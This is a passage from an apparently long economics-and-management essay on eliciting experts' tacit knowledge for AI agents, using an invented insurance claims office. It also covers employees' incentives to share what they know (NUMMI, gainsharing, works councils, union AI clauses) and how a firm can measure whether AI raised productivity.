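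Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, a report for the US Army, explain why specialists struggle to state their rules. Studies of fire commanders had found that they rarely compared options. Recognising a fire as a familiar type gave a commander a goal, signs to watch for and a usual response. If there was time, the commander imagined carrying out the response, and changed or rejected it if it wouldn't work. One commander who had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass saw that the usual harness would fail, rejected another standard piece of equipment, and then settled on a ladder belt, without ever comparing the three with each other. Someone who decides like this has no rule to report, and if asked for one, may give a tidy account that doesn't match how they made the decision.

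Expertise also shows mainly in unusual cases, because any trained person can handle the routine ones. An expert who lists general rules will therefore mostly repeat the training manual.

### Interviews about a single past case

Klein's firm developed the critical decision method to get around this problem. The interviewer asks about one real incident, usually from the past three months, in which a less experienced person might have failed. The expert first tells the whole story with few interruptions. The two then build a timeline, often with a map, and go through the incident again, stopping wherever the expert's understanding of the situation changed or another action was possible. At each stop the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what else they could have done, whether an earlier case came to mind, and what would have happened if they had done nothing.

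In the fire studies, these questions revealed that commanders used the colour of smoke to judge how hot a fire was. They also revealed that one commander had ordered a crowd to move back because of the memory of a billboard that had crashed into the street when its supports burned away. In the claims office, an interviewer would learn little from asking "How do you spot an old leak?" and more from asking "What made you stop when you read Tuesday's file?"

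Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, recommend this family of interviews for uncertain work that depends on judgement. A simpler interview is enough if the firm only needs to know what somebody did. Someone then has to analyse the answers and turn them into something colleagues can use more easily than a folder of transcripts.

Prompting of this kind raised the share of steps that the surgeons described from 44% to 66%. The surgeons still left out a third of the steps, and probably more, because the full list came from the same kind of interview and so lacked any step that no surgeon mentioned. Interviewing several experts helps, because if three experts each missed a third of the steps at random, all three would miss only about 4%. But people who trained together probably miss many of the same steps.

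The method depends on memory, which favours dramatic cases over common ones. Klein loosely based it on an older method, which AHRQ, a US health agency, describes in a guide. That guide, *Critical Incident Technique*, warns that people may be reluctant to take part if their performance might be scrutinised, and calls the older method's reliability questionable. Choosing the right people to interview is also hard. Firms tend to go by rank or years of service, which are imperfect guides to skill, and the best people are often too busy, so a junior colleague comes instead. A manager should worry if every story ends well, if the answers are as vague as "you look at the whole picture", or if novices who read the notes do no better.

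AI may make such interviews cheaper. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) describes an agent that questions a company's employees one after another to reconstruct the description of a database. The agent recovered 94.9% of the information, often without reaching the employee who originally supplied it. However, the companies and employees were simulated, and a database is much easier to describe than a feeling about a file.

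### Watching the work and taking part in it

Some knowledge only comes out while the expert is working. An apprentice watches, does the simplest parts under supervision, gets corrected, and gradually takes on harder parts. Surgeons sum this up as "see one, do one, teach one". *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) describes much the same arrangement in law, consulting and finance, where junior staff do routine tasks in return for training and the prospect of promotion.

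An apprentice can learn things the expert might never think to mention, such as how hard to press or what tone to use on a phone call. The expert also has to react to the novice's mistakes, which reveals standards that an interview would miss. But apprenticeship teaches only one or two people at a time and leaves no record. An apprentice may never see a rare case, and will copy the expert's bad habits along with the good ones. Watching alone also doesn't show what the expert considered and rejected, so it helps to ask about each surprising step soon afterwards.

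An apprenticeship has failed if the novice still cannot work alone after years alongside experts. Ide quotes a chief of surgery who said of newly qualified surgeons, "They haven't had any experience doing it." Robotic systems let senior surgeons operate with less help, so their trainees had done less of the work. Ide also cites a 1995 study by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, which found that a country that loses one generation of nuclear weapons engineers may come close to having to reinvent the weapon, even though the general principles are published.

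### Paired meetings and cash prizes

The best evidence on how colleagues learn from each other comes from an experiment reported in *Workplace Knowledge Flows* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2020). It took place in the summer of 2017 at a company that sells television, phone and internet services to people who call in. The company assigned calls to its sales agents at random, so no agent got easier customers on average. Even so, an agent at the 75th percentile brought in about 48% more revenue per call than one at the 25th percentile.

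The economists randomly divided 52 managers, with their 653 agents, into four groups. Every agent got a random partner, and the company displayed each pair's joint sales. The first group did nothing more. In the second, partners met early in the week with worksheets that asked about their hardest call and what they could have done better. They wrote down each other's advice, and pairs who handed in their worksheets could meet again over a free lunch. In the third group, pairs competed each week for prizes worth about $50 each, such as golf vouchers, for the biggest percentage rise in joint revenue per call. The fourth group had both the meetings and the prizes. The experiment lasted four weeks, and the economists tracked sales for another 20 weeks.

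| Group | Revenue per call during the four weeks | Over the next 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 24% higher | 18% to 21% higher |
| Prizes | 13% higher | No clear difference |
| Meetings and prizes | About the same as meetings alone | 18% to 21% higher |

The prizes seem to have made people try harder while the prizes lasted, whereas the meetings taught them something. Agents whose partners were in the better half of sellers gained more, and weak sellers with strong partners gained the most. Strong sellers with weak partners did no worse than before. Between 72% and 82% of the worksheets contained specific advice, such as what to say when a customer fails a credit check, and the rest held only encouragement, such as "stay positive". Agents whose worksheets recorded specific advice had the largest lasting gains, so a firm holding similar meetings could check whether its employees are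 writing down such advice.

Sales managers had expected the prizes to get people to share what they knew. Sandvik and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was that people were reluctant to ask for help, not that experts were unwilling to give it. One agent said an "intimidation factor" had kept her from approaching the best sellers until the meetings gave her an excuse. The conclusion may not hold where people fear for their jobs. These agents had little to lose by helping, because they had spare time between calls and helping rarely affected their own pay.

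The size of the gain is uncertain too. The published version of *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, in the Quarterly Journal of Economics, gives a more cautious figure of more than 15%. Many agents left within months, as is common in the industry, but the gain was similar among those who stayed. Meetings also spread only methods that somebody already has. Neither the firm nor an AI can use what the partners said unless somebody keeps the worksheets.

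### Standard work that the team can change

Standard work is a written description of the best way a team currently knows to do a job. Toyota's factories made it famous. The people who do the job write down the steps in order, with the reason for any step that is easy to skip, and everyone follows the sheet. When somebody finds a better way, the team tries it and, if it works, updates the sheet the same week. At NUMMI, a car plant that General Motors and Toyota ran together in California from 1984, the teams timed their own jobs and wrote the standards, which in most American plants was the engineers' job.

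A task sheet that staff update themselves captures improvements as they happen, which an interview every few years cannot do. It also reveals disagreements, because two people who do the same step differently have to discuss why. It suits repeated work much better than exceptions. A sheet for opening a claim could be nearly complete, while one for suspected fraud would soon turn into a list of special cases. The method also fails if managers use the sheet to raise targets. The signs of failure are easy to see: the sheet is two years old, all the changes come from head office, or staff do the job differently when nobody is checking.

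### Learning from recorded work

A firm can give an AI examples of experts' work and have it find the patterns, instead of asking the experts what they do. The firm has to collect records of the work, mark which cases went well, remove private information, and check what the AI has learned against new cases. The customer-support assistant that learned from top agents' chats was built with this kind of process. The patterns it learned stayed inside the model, but in a newer approach, the model writes them out in words.

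Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this on maths tutoring. They used 700 conversations with young pupils, each ending in a pupil's mistake, such as answering 99 to 6 × 9 + 2. Each conversation came with a novice tutor's actual reply and an expert's account of what they would have said. They gave examples to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked it to write down the steps that experts follow. For comparison, they used a three-step guide that earlier researchers had based on interviews with expert tutors.

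Cho and colleagues then asked 456 people who had never tutored maths to reply to pupils' mistakes. People who had read the AI's guide came closer to the experts' standard than people who had read the guide the experts wrote. The AI had mostly picked up how experts talk to pupils, and it needed example conversations to write a guide with this advantage. They also found that the AI did better when it could choose the number of steps itself.

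The evidence is weaker because GPT-4o both wrote the guides and scored the replies, although the researchers checked its scores on 40 replies against those of experienced human tutors. None of the new replies reached a pupil, so nobody knows whether they would have helped pupils learn.

An AI trained on records misses whatever nobody recorded, and it also learns the office's mistakes, such as habitually refusing a kind of claim that the policy covers. A firm should suspect these problems if the AI does well on ordinary cases but badly on exceptions, or gets worse after the rules change.

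### Written instructions and tests for AI agents

Agents can also read instructions while they work. Developers call a packaged set of instructions a skill. It is a folder with a text file describing how to do a type of task, and sometimes templates or small programs. A team can correct a mistake in a minute by editing the file, without retraining the model.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such instructions help by testing 18 combinations of AI models and the software around them on 87 work tasks, with and without human-written instructions. A program checked each result. Instructions raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4 to 26 percentage points. Instructions can also replace some computing power. On the same software, GLM 5.1 passed 33% of the tasks without instructions and 58% with them, while the stronger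 GPT-5.5 passed 52% without them.

Long manuals did worse than short ones. *SoK* (2026), a survey that used an earlier version of the same test, reports that focused guidance raised the pass rate by 18.8 points and exhaustive documentation lowered it by 2.9. A team that adds a paragraph to the instructions after every error may end up with a worse agent. Li's team also found that agents usually opened the instructions when they needed them, but many still failed.

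Li and colleagues did not allow instructions to contain the answer to any particular task, because an agent could otherwise pass the test by copying. A firm has to follow the same rule with its own test cases, and it needs to choose those cases before anyone starts writing the instructions.

### An invented example: fifty claims held back

Suppose a claims team wants an AI agent to handle exceptions, the claims that the office's ordinary rules do not settle. The team's best adjuster decides most of them, and the office closed 250 last year. Before anyone interviews the adjuster, the team picks 50 of those at random and locks them away. Two other senior handlers agree on the right outcome for each, using later evidence such as appeals and surveyors' reports, because some of the adjuster's decisions were wrong.

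An interviewer then goes through 12 of the other 200 claims with the adjuster, choosing ones that a newer handler would probably have got wrong. For two weeks the adjuster also writes a one-line explanation for every new claim that departs from the rules. The team turns all this into two pages of instructions. One instruction is that overlapping brown rings on a ceiling mean an old leak, which the policy does not cover. Another lists the kinds of claim that the agent must pass to a person.

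The agent decides each of the 50 claims twice, once with the instructions and once without. It sees each file only as it stood on the day the claim arrived.

| Result on the 50 claims | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision | 29 | 38 |
| Passed to a person | 4 | 7 |
| Wrong decision | 17 | 5 |

With the instructions, the agent correctly decided 11 claims that it had not decided correctly before, and got two wrong that it had previously got right. If the instructions made no real difference, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time, so they very probably helped. The agent's future accuracy is less certain. It got 76% right, but with only 50 claims the true rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 86%.

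The two losses are more useful to the team than the average. In one, a new leak had started beside an old stain, and the agent followed the rule about brown rings and refused the claim. The adjuster would have asked for a plumber's report, but hadn't thought to say so. The team adds that step. It now needs new claims to test the revised version fairly, because it wrote the added instruction with one of the original 50 in mind.

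Even if the agent then refuses no valid claim in 50 new cases, the team could not promise that it never will. When something has not happened in n cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, which here is 6%. That would be up to 15 wrongful refusals in a year with 250 exceptions, so a person should keep reading the refusals for a while.

### Who will be the next expert?

The agent in this example can answer more claims because it draws on an adjuster's years of experience. If it also takes over the simple claims that new handlers learn on, the office may have no experienced adjusters left to interview in 20 years. Ide has built an economic model of this danger.

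In the model, people spend 20 years as novices and 20 as experts. Experts can either hire novices or rent machines to do routine tasks. A novice who works for several experts picks up the skill of the best one, unless the novice's own new idea is better. Novices accept lower wages because they are learning, but they have no savings, so they cannot pay an expert to choose them over a cheap machine. They also cannot tell beforehand which experts are best, so good experts cannot charge for what they teach. Experts therefore automate more junior work than is good for society. If machines are cheap enough, each generation learns less than the one before, and growth eventually stops.

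Ide estimates the effect on the growth of output per head, in percentage points a year, as

100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a × x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

Here g is the growth rate before AI (2%), a is the share of entry-level tasks that AI takes over, and x is the share of growth that comes from experts passing on their know-how, which Ide sets at 65%. θ measures how widely experts differ in skill (0.5), and T is the length of each career stage (20 years). If AI takes over 5% of entry-level tasks, annual growth falls by about 0.05 percentage points. If it takes over 30%, annual growth falls by about 0.35 points. Even if AI also raised output by a one-time 7%, an optimistic forecast, the 0.35-point loss would cancel that gain within 20 years and leave output about 14% lower in 2100 than without AI.

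Ide calls this an illustration, not a forecast, and the result depends heavily on x. If only a third of growth came from passing on know-how, the 0.35 points would shrink to about 0.09. The calculation also assumes that novices learn equally well from all junior tasks, that AI replaces novices without helping them, and that it does not speed up invention. If firms created new junior jobs after 20 years, growth would recover, but the lost knowledge would still cancel out the one-time gain.

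In the model, AI assistants for experts soften the loss by helping people who learned too little when they were young, but they also make learning less worthwhile. The evidence on jobs is mixed. Ide cites research that found employment of early-career workers fell by about 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, and other research that found gains for the young.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that machines do only junior work. If AI could also do what the experts do, losing them would do much less harm. But no firm can be sure AI will be able to do so in 20 years, and a firm that pays to train people may see them leave for a rival, so the market is unlikely to provide enough training on its own. The claims office could have juniors decide some claims before they see the agent's answer, and sit with the adjuster on the claims the agent passes to the adjuster. That would be slower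 than letting the agent do everything, so the office might not do it.

### Will stronger models need less of this?

The next model may not need all this effort, and the evidence for that is getting stronger. In the earlier version of SkillsBench, agents that wrote their own instructions did slightly worse than agents with none, and in the latest version they did 8 to 12 points worse on the three combinations tested. But in May, *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) described agents whose own instructions helped, though less than human-written ones. By October, *Skill∞* (2026) reported a method that improves its instructions automatically and passed 60.7% of 83 tasks, compared with 56.4% for human-written instructions and 45.5% for none.

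Human instructions still did better in finance, science and cybersecurity, and equally well in office work. But those categories are small. Finance had nine tasks, so an 11-point lead there is a difference of one task. The automatic method had its clearest lead in mathematics and software, where human instructions had helped least in SkillsBench, probably because models' training already covers those fields well.

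More capable models may also gain less from instructions. On the same software, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 11 points and its successor, Opus 4.8, gained 8. But that difference is small, and GPT-5.5, which scored highest without instructions, gained 16. Newer models outperform all of these and may need less help with general professional methods.

Those tests mostly cover knowledge that many specialists share, rather than local facts such as which garage pads its bills. A strong model may spot local facts in the office's files without an interview, and before any adjuster does, but only if the files reveal them. Some questions are for the insurer to decide, such as whether to pay a loyal customer whose claim just misses the terms, and a model can only guess what the insurer wants until somebody tells it.

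Better models reduce the value of long written manuals, and probably of interviews about general technique, but they make good records more useful because they can learn more from those records. A team that has time for only one thing should collect past cases with known outcomes. Its instructions may be out of date when the next model arrives, but it will need the cases to test whether that model is better.

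## Giving employees reasons to share: job security, pay and rights over work data

The adjuster in the invented example spent two weeks explaining decisions for an AI agent. A real adjuster would first want to know what the insurer planned to do once the agent worked. The insurer might sincerely promise that nobody would lose their job, then change its mind a year later when it saw how much it could save. Economists call this a commitment problem. The employer gains by making the promise but may later gain by breaking it, so employees who see this have little reason to believe the promise.

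### Why a written promise is not enough

The insurer could put the promise in the adjuster's contract, but a court would struggle to enforce it. If the insurer dismisses the adjuster and blames falling sales, a judge can't easily establish whether that was the real reason. It is even harder to prove that a higher target or a worse shift was meant as punishment.

The economists Robert Gibbons and Rebecca Henderson study relational contracts, which are agreements that the two sides cannot fully spell out beforehand or prove to an outsider afterwards. Each side keeps such an agreement only as long as future cooperation is worth more than the gain from cheating. Suppose openness among the claims staff is worth $200,000 a year to the insurer, and that learning their methods and then dismissing half of them would bring a one-time gain of $500,000. If the insurer values a dollar next year at 90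 cents today, breaking the promise would cost it

$200,000 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = $200,000 × 9 = $1.8 million

in lost openness, so it keeps the promise. If it expects to need the team for only two more years, the loss is $200,000 × (0.9 + 0.81) = $342,000, and dismissing people pays. The staff can make a similar guess about the insurer's plans and hold back from the start.

AI makes the promise harder to believe even when the team has no end date. A car company needs a worker's goodwill every year if that worker keeps having new ideas. But if an AI retains most of what the adjuster knows, what the adjuster shares later is worth much less. If it is worth $50,000 a year, the insurer would lose only $450,000 by breaking the promise, less than the $500,000 it would gain.

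Both sides also need to agree on what counts as cooperation. In Toyota's factories, workers pull a cord when they see a problem, and the assembly line stops if nobody can fix it quickly. The worker has to trust that a supervisor won't punish an honest mistake, and the supervisor has to trust that the worker isn't pulling the cord just to rest. Adler, Goldoftas and Levine (1997), in *Stability and Change at NUMMI*, report that Toyota's managers argued hard over whether to install the cord in California, because they wondered if American workers would pull it to rest.

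An employer's past affects whether workers believe its promises. In 1984 General Motors announced that it wanted teams and joint problem-solving in its factories. A leaked memo then suggested that the company planned to use the new union contract to cut jobs. Many union leaders believed for the rest of the decade that any new way of working was a trick to speed up the line.

### Job security at NUMMI

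NUMMI, the California car plant that GM and Toyota ran together, opened in 1984 on the site of one of GM's worst factories. Joel Smith, a union official, recalled that workers at the old factory used to tell each other, "Don't show that guy next door how to do your job," because they expected management to give one of them both jobs.

The new plant hired most of its first workers from the old one. Under the 1985 contract, it agreed not to lay anyone off unless forced to by "severe economic conditions that threaten the long term viability of the Company". Before any layoffs, it would cut managers' pay, bring contracted-out work back in-house and ask for volunteers to leave. This made the promise easier to check, because workers could see whether managers had taken a pay cut.

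Adler and colleagues report that within two years, NUMMI's productivity was 40% higher than that of GM's typical assembly plant and almost twice that of the old factory in its best years. GM spent more than $45 billion on acquisitions and automation between 1980 and 1985. NUMMI had about 10 to 20% less automation than a typical GM plant making compact cars, yet by 1986 it was GM's most productive plant.

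Weak sales tested the promise in 1987 and 1988, when the plant ran at less than 65% of capacity. It had 264 more workers than it needed, roughly a tenth of the hourly workforce. Instead of laying them off, managers sent workers on training courses, gave them painting and maintenance work that contractors used to do, and had some help prepare the next model. At the basic wage in the 1985 contract, 264 workers cost about $7 million a year before benefits.

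In return for the guarantee, the workers' union gave up the right to strike over work standards and over health and safety. It also gave up a GM scheme that gave long-serving workers who lost their jobs close to full pay until retirement.

It is hard to say how much of the plant's success came from the guarantee, because Toyota changed nearly everything at once, including production methods, managers and training, which rose to more than 250 hours in a worker's first six months. Many workers had also been through the closure of the old plant in 1982 and had few other well-paid jobs to go to. The guarantee probably helped the other changes work. Mark Hogan, the senior GM manager there, thought workers offered ideas because they knew no one would lose a job as a result.

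GM found the arrangement difficult to copy. Jeffrey Liker, who advised the company, recalled that a vice-president ordered a manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make another plant look the same. The manager knew this wouldn't work because photographs couldn't capture good relations with the union.

Workers offered fewer suggestions over time despite their job security. The share who made at least one a year reached 94% in 1992 but fell to 87% by 1996, while suggestions per worker fell from 4.6 to 3.2. Workers complained of fewer team meetings and less rotation between jobs, and new recruits started on 70% of full pay, down from 85%. GM withdrew during its bankruptcy in 2009, and Toyota closed the plant the next year. The job-security clause had protected workers from losing their jobs because of their own suggestions, but it didn't oblige the owners to keep the plant open.

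### Moving people between jobs

A job guarantee costs a firm less to keep when its workers can do more than one job. Carmichael and MacLeod (1993), in *Multiskilling, Technical Change and the Japanese Firm*, argue that large Japanese firms won their workers' cooperation with new technology largely by training them for several jobs. Workers with several skills lose little if an idea eliminates one of their jobs. NUMMI had one category of production worker, compared with more than 80 at the old factory, and most of its workers rotated between tasks.

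Rotation also weakens the ratchet effect. A handler who expects to move from motor claims to home claims in January can use a faster method openly in December, because somebody else will face the higher target. Wei (2020), in *Can job rotation eliminate the Ratchet effect*, tested this in a controlled experiment and found a smaller ratchet effect when workers knew they would rotate. *Job transfers and incentives in complex organizations* uses the same logic to explain why Soviet enterprises and the American military regularly moved people to new posts, even though this meant losing skills specific to the old posts.

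That loss matters a great deal in a claims office, where a handler who changes department every year may never learn which garage pads its repair bills. The colleague who inherits the higher target may also resent it. Multiskilling protects people less if AI takes over the routine part of every kind of claim at once than if it takes over one kind entirely.

Job security may not extend to everyone. Carmichael and MacLeod's model leads to a split between permanent and temporary workers, and Toyota's Japanese factories did employ many temporary staff with little security. If an insurer guarantees its permanent jobs but fills the rest with agency staff, the agency staff will probably keep their methods to themselves.

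### Paying for shared gains

Gainsharing pays employees a set share of the savings or extra output they help create. In the claims office, suppose the plan allows one hour per claim and pays its ten handlers for half of the hours they save, split equally. One handler then finds an AI method that cuts the time per claim from 60 minutes to 54.

| What the handler does | Claims settled per week | Hours saved | Weekly bonus for each handler |
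|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the method | 400 | 0 | None |
| Uses it openly, alone | 404 | 4.4 | 13 minutes' pay |
| Teaches all ten | 444 | 44.4 | 2 hours 13 minutes' pay |

The handler earns ten times as much by teaching the others as by using the method alone, which would not happen under a bonus for individual output. But a handler who hides the method gains four free hours a week, and some people would prefer that to the pay. Those hours are worth less, though, when spent at a desk looking busy than at home.

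The plan works only if the handlers believe the one-hour allowance will last. If the insurer lowers it to 54 minutes after a year, the bonus disappears. The insurer can reduce this fear by fixing the allowance for several years and agreeing in advance on a lump sum for any later change. The insurer also needs enough claims to fill the saved time. If only 400 arrive each week, it would be paying a bonus for idle hours and would be tempted to cut staff.

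In a 1992 study, Roger Kaufman examined 112 firms that used Improshare, a plan that usually splits the value of saved hours equally between the firm and its staff. Productivity in the median firm rose by more than 8% in the first year and by about 17.5% by the third, then levelled off. These figures may overstate the plan's effect, because firms that did badly with it may have been less likely to take part in the study, and firms that introduce such plans often change other things at the same time.

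NUMMI had no gainsharing plan in its first years, so gainsharing cannot explain the early jump in productivity. The plan it introduced in 1991 was based on quality and efficiency and guaranteed $600 for the first year. NUMMI also paid small rewards for individual suggestions, and deliberately paid less for saving labour than for saving materials. An idea that saved one person's labour, worth about $50,000 a year, earned around $70, while one that saved the same amount in materials earned about $1,100. The plant did not intend to lay people off, so it gained less from saving labour.

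A firm can also pay employees directly for AI methods they share. In Sialkot, researchers offered cutters a month's earnings for showing the owner that they could use the new die. A claims office might pay a handler if five colleagues are still using their instructions after three months. Deciding whom to pay is hard, because most useful instructions build on somebody else's.

Paying employees for using AI is simpler but easier to game. In 2025 the British law firm Shoosmiths offered its staff £1 million to share if they entered a million prompts into Microsoft's Copilot within a year. A shared target doesn't single anyone out, but this one rewards the number of prompts rather than useful methods.

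None of these payments is large enough to replace a career. Suppose the adjuster earns $60,000 and believes that helping to train the agent raises the chance of losing the job by 10 percentage points. If losing it would cost a year's pay, the expected loss is $6,000, and a $500 bonus will seem insultingly small.

### Giving employees a say over AI and their records

Employees may be more open if they have a say in how their employer uses records of their work. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that few people would willingly train an apprentice designed to replace them, but that companies ask for much the same when they train AI on their experts' work. They want laws that support workers' ownership of their capabilities, partly because people will invest less in skills that an employer can copy for free.

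Acemoglu and colleagues don't specify who would own which records. This matters because if each worker sells their records separately, the firm may be able to learn the same methods from a colleague. They also call for more worker influence through unions and other organisations and for limits on intrusive monitoring.

Germany already has a strong version of this influence. Employees in many workplaces there elect a works council. Under the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor people's behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system has also been able to bring in an expert at the employer's expense.

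The German rule covers monitoring rather than AI itself. In 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, partly because the employer couldn't see what they did there. A works council can therefore do more about a system that records every claim than about one that a handler uses through a private account. Negotiations also take time, and a company may avoid them by not collecting useful records.

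Some American unions have won specific terms on the use of AI. Under the 2023 contract between film and television writers and the studios, companies may not require writers to use AI writing software and must tell them if material they are given came from AI. The contract did not settle whether studios could train AI on the writers' scripts, but the union reserved the right to object.

Actors' 2023 contract comes closer to paying them for a copy of their work. A studio needs an actor's consent to make a digital replica, and if the replica performs scenes the actor would have played, the studio pays for the days the actor would have worked. The same year, hotel workers in Las Vegas won the right to $2,000 for each year of service if technology eliminates their job.

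The actors' terms would be hard to apply in an insurance office. If the insurer paid the adjuster for every exception the agent decided, it would save no labour cost. It could pay a small fee per claim instead, but unlike an actor's face, the rule about brown rings on a ceiling may not belong to one person, because the adjuster may have learned it from a colleague or a textbook. Under the hotel workers' terms, the employer doesn't need to trace where the knowledge came from, because it pays for the lost job.

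The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank with close links to unions, supports AI clauses in union contracts but doubts that special AI laws would help workers much. It argues that technology harms workers mainly when employers have too much power over pay, and that stronger unions and low unemployment would help them more than such laws. About 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, and the rest depend mostly on their employer's goodwill or on finding another job. There is little evidence on whether AI clauses make employees more willing to share what they know, as opposed to better protected.

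### Clear plans and trusted leaders

*The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses a Gallup panel that surveyed more than 30,000 American employees between 2023 and early 2026, many of them several times. Employees who said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI were about 27 percentage points more likely to use it at least a few times a week. That is a large gap, since about 27% of all workers used it that often by early 2026.

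The figure adjusts for age, education and opinions of the workplace, but it is still a correlation. People who use AI every day are more likely to notice the company's plan for it. Senior leaders also use AI far more than other staff and presumably know the plan because they wrote it, but the calculation does not appear to adjust for rank.

Trust in leaders was only weakly linked to how often employees used AI. Employees whose trust was one standard deviation higher were about 1.6 percentage points more likely to be frequent users. Trust was more clearly linked to what they used it for. Among employees who used AI at all, 37% of those with high trust used it to learn new things, compared with 28% of those with low trust. The two groups were equally likely to use it to automate basic tasks.

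Makridis also asked people how much they thought AI had raised their productivity. He followed the same people over time and found that frequent users perceived gains 0.61 to 0.72 standard deviations larger when they trusted their leaders more. The estimates are imprecise, with the lower one compatible with anything from about 0.1 to 1.1. The link also almost disappears in a simple comparison between people. Makridis does not claim to have shown that trust causes the gains.

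Perceived productivity may also differ from output. METR's programmers felt faster with AI but were slower. Someone who gets a better boss may feel more positive about everything at work, including the software. Danish workers reported larger benefits from chatbots where employers encouraged their use, but these reports are hard to interpret for the same reasons. Neither survey shows whether employees told anyone what they had learned.

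Still, a clear plan costs much less than a guarantee of employment, and it helps a little with the commitment problem because staff who know what the insurer has promised can tell when it breaks its word. In Makridis's data, the employees most likely to report a clear plan had recently received useful feedback, so a conversation with a supervisor may make a plan clearer than an announcement from head office would.

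### When the employer should not promise

A guarantee of employment can keep people in work that no longer needs doing. NUMMI could afford to train its surplus workers because it expected sales to recover, and in 1991 it opened a truck line that needed 700 more people. An insurer whose AI permanently handles half of its claims cannot keep the staff who used to handle them in training indefinitely. If it has promised to keep everyone, it may put off a reorganisation that would benefit its customers.

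New firms can avoid this difficulty because they have no existing staff to reassure. Start-ups built around AI employ fewer people than comparable firms, and they can design jobs before they hire anyone. An established insurer that spends two years negotiating might lose business to such a start-up, and its employees would lose their jobs anyway.

Economists disagree about whether competition makes it harder for firms to keep their promises. Carmichael and MacLeod (2000), in *Worker cooperation and the ratchet effect*, argue that in competitive markets firms will cut piece rates and workers will hide their ideas. They find exceptions where competition was weaker, including nineteenth-century English cotton spinning and Lincoln Electric, an American welding company known for combining piece rates with guaranteed employment.

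However, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval found in laboratory experiments that competition in the labour market almost eliminated the ratchet effect (*Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, 2011). Both findings may be right, because they concern different things that workers hide. Workers who reveal unusual ability can take it to a firm that pays more, but if they reveal a clever method, their employer keeps it and rivals may copy it too. The adjuster has some of both, and AI turns more of the ability into a method that the insurer can keep.

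An insurer that already expects to cut jobs should not promise to keep them. Employees will probably work out the truth, and those who remain will not believe the next promise. The insurer can still offer terms that a court can check without knowing anyone's motives, such as a period of notice or a fixed sum for anyone who loses a job.

In the adjuster's case, the insurer could agree to pay $60,000 if it ends the job within two years. The payment would cover the loss the adjuster fears, and the insurer would pay nothing if it kept the adjuster on. An insurer that secretly planned to dismiss 20 people would owe $1.2 million on the same terms. An insurer's willingness to sign would therefore give staff better evidence of its plans than a spoken assurance.

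Under such an agreement, even an honest insurer would have to pay if a recession forced the dismissals, because nobody has to prove the reason for them. Two years may be too short to reassure a 40-year-old adjuster and too long for an insurer that cannot predict what the next model will be able to do. They could agree on a shorter period and renew it each time the insurer wants to record more of the adjuster's work.

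## Judging whether a company has gained

An insurer that gives its handlers half of the hours they save needs a figure for those hours that the handlers believe. A board deciding whether to renew a large AI contract needs a similar figure. A sound way to get one has five steps.

1. Record a baseline of output, quality and cost before the AI arrives.
2. Choose a comparison group that goes without the AI, at random if possible.
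3. Measure finished work and its quality, not how much people use the tool.
4. Count the full cost, including licences, usage bills, training and the time other people spend checking.
5. Allow for delay, and fix the date of the verdict in advance.

### Twenty claims offices

Suppose the insurer has 20 claims offices with ten handlers each and gives AI to ten offices picked at random. A year later, it compares the autumn months with the same months before it introduced the AI. The AI offices have gone from settling 400 claims a week to 440. The other offices have gone from 380 to 399, because mild weather brought simpler claims everywhere.

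| What the insurer compares | Apparent gain from AI |
|---|---|
| AI offices now and a year ago | 10% |
| AI offices now and the other offices now | 10% |
| Growth in the AI offices and growth in the others | 4.8% |
| The same, counting only claims that stayed settled | 2.6% |

The first figure includes the effect of the mild weather, and the second includes a lead that the AI offices already had. Both happen to be about 10%, which might reassure a manager who calculated both. Dividing the AI offices' growth by the other offices' growth (1.10 ÷ 1.05) removes both errors and leaves a gain of 4.8%.

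Customers of the AI offices also reopened 6% of settled claims, up from 4%, while the rate at the other offices stayed at 4%. Counting only claims that stayed settled, the AI offices went from 384 to about 414 a week, and their gain over the other offices falls to 2.6%.

The licence may be the smallest cost. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American finance chiefs, found that the median large firm expected to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median small firm $357. At $45 an hour, $258 buys less than six hours of work. Heavy use of agents costs far more, and a notice in FM magazine's *Businesses foresee productivity gains as AI adoption accelerates* (October 2026) reported that AI costs were over budget at many companies in one survey.

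Suppose licences for the claims offices cost $300 a handler, or $3,000 an office. Two days' training for ten people costs $7,200 in wages, and a supervisor who spends three hours a week sampling AI-written letters costs about $6,800 a year. If each handler costs $90,000 a year, the 2.6% gain is worth about $23,000 per office, provided there are claims waiting. The office comes out about $6,000 ahead in the first year and $13,000 ahead in the second.

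Even this careful result might be luck. Suppose that growth in claims normally varies between offices by about 5 percentage points (one standard deviation). With n offices in each group, the margin of error on the difference is roughly

2 × 5 × √(2 ÷ n)

With ten offices in each group, the margin of error is about 4.5 points either way, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of 2% to a gain of 7%. With 40 in each group, the range would be about 0.4% to 4.8%. Many firms have too few comparable units to detect a gain of 2 or 3%, so a manager there who sees no effect can't conclude that there isn't one.

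Allowing for delay is the hardest step, because a firm can excuse any bad result as the bottom of a J-curve, the early dip before gains arrive. The insurer can guard against this by writing down at the start what should improve before output does. If it is redesigning the whole process, the share of claims going through the new process should rise within months, and handlers should have to redo fewer claims. If neither has happened by the agreed date, the redesign has probably failed.

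### Usage, optimism and job cuts

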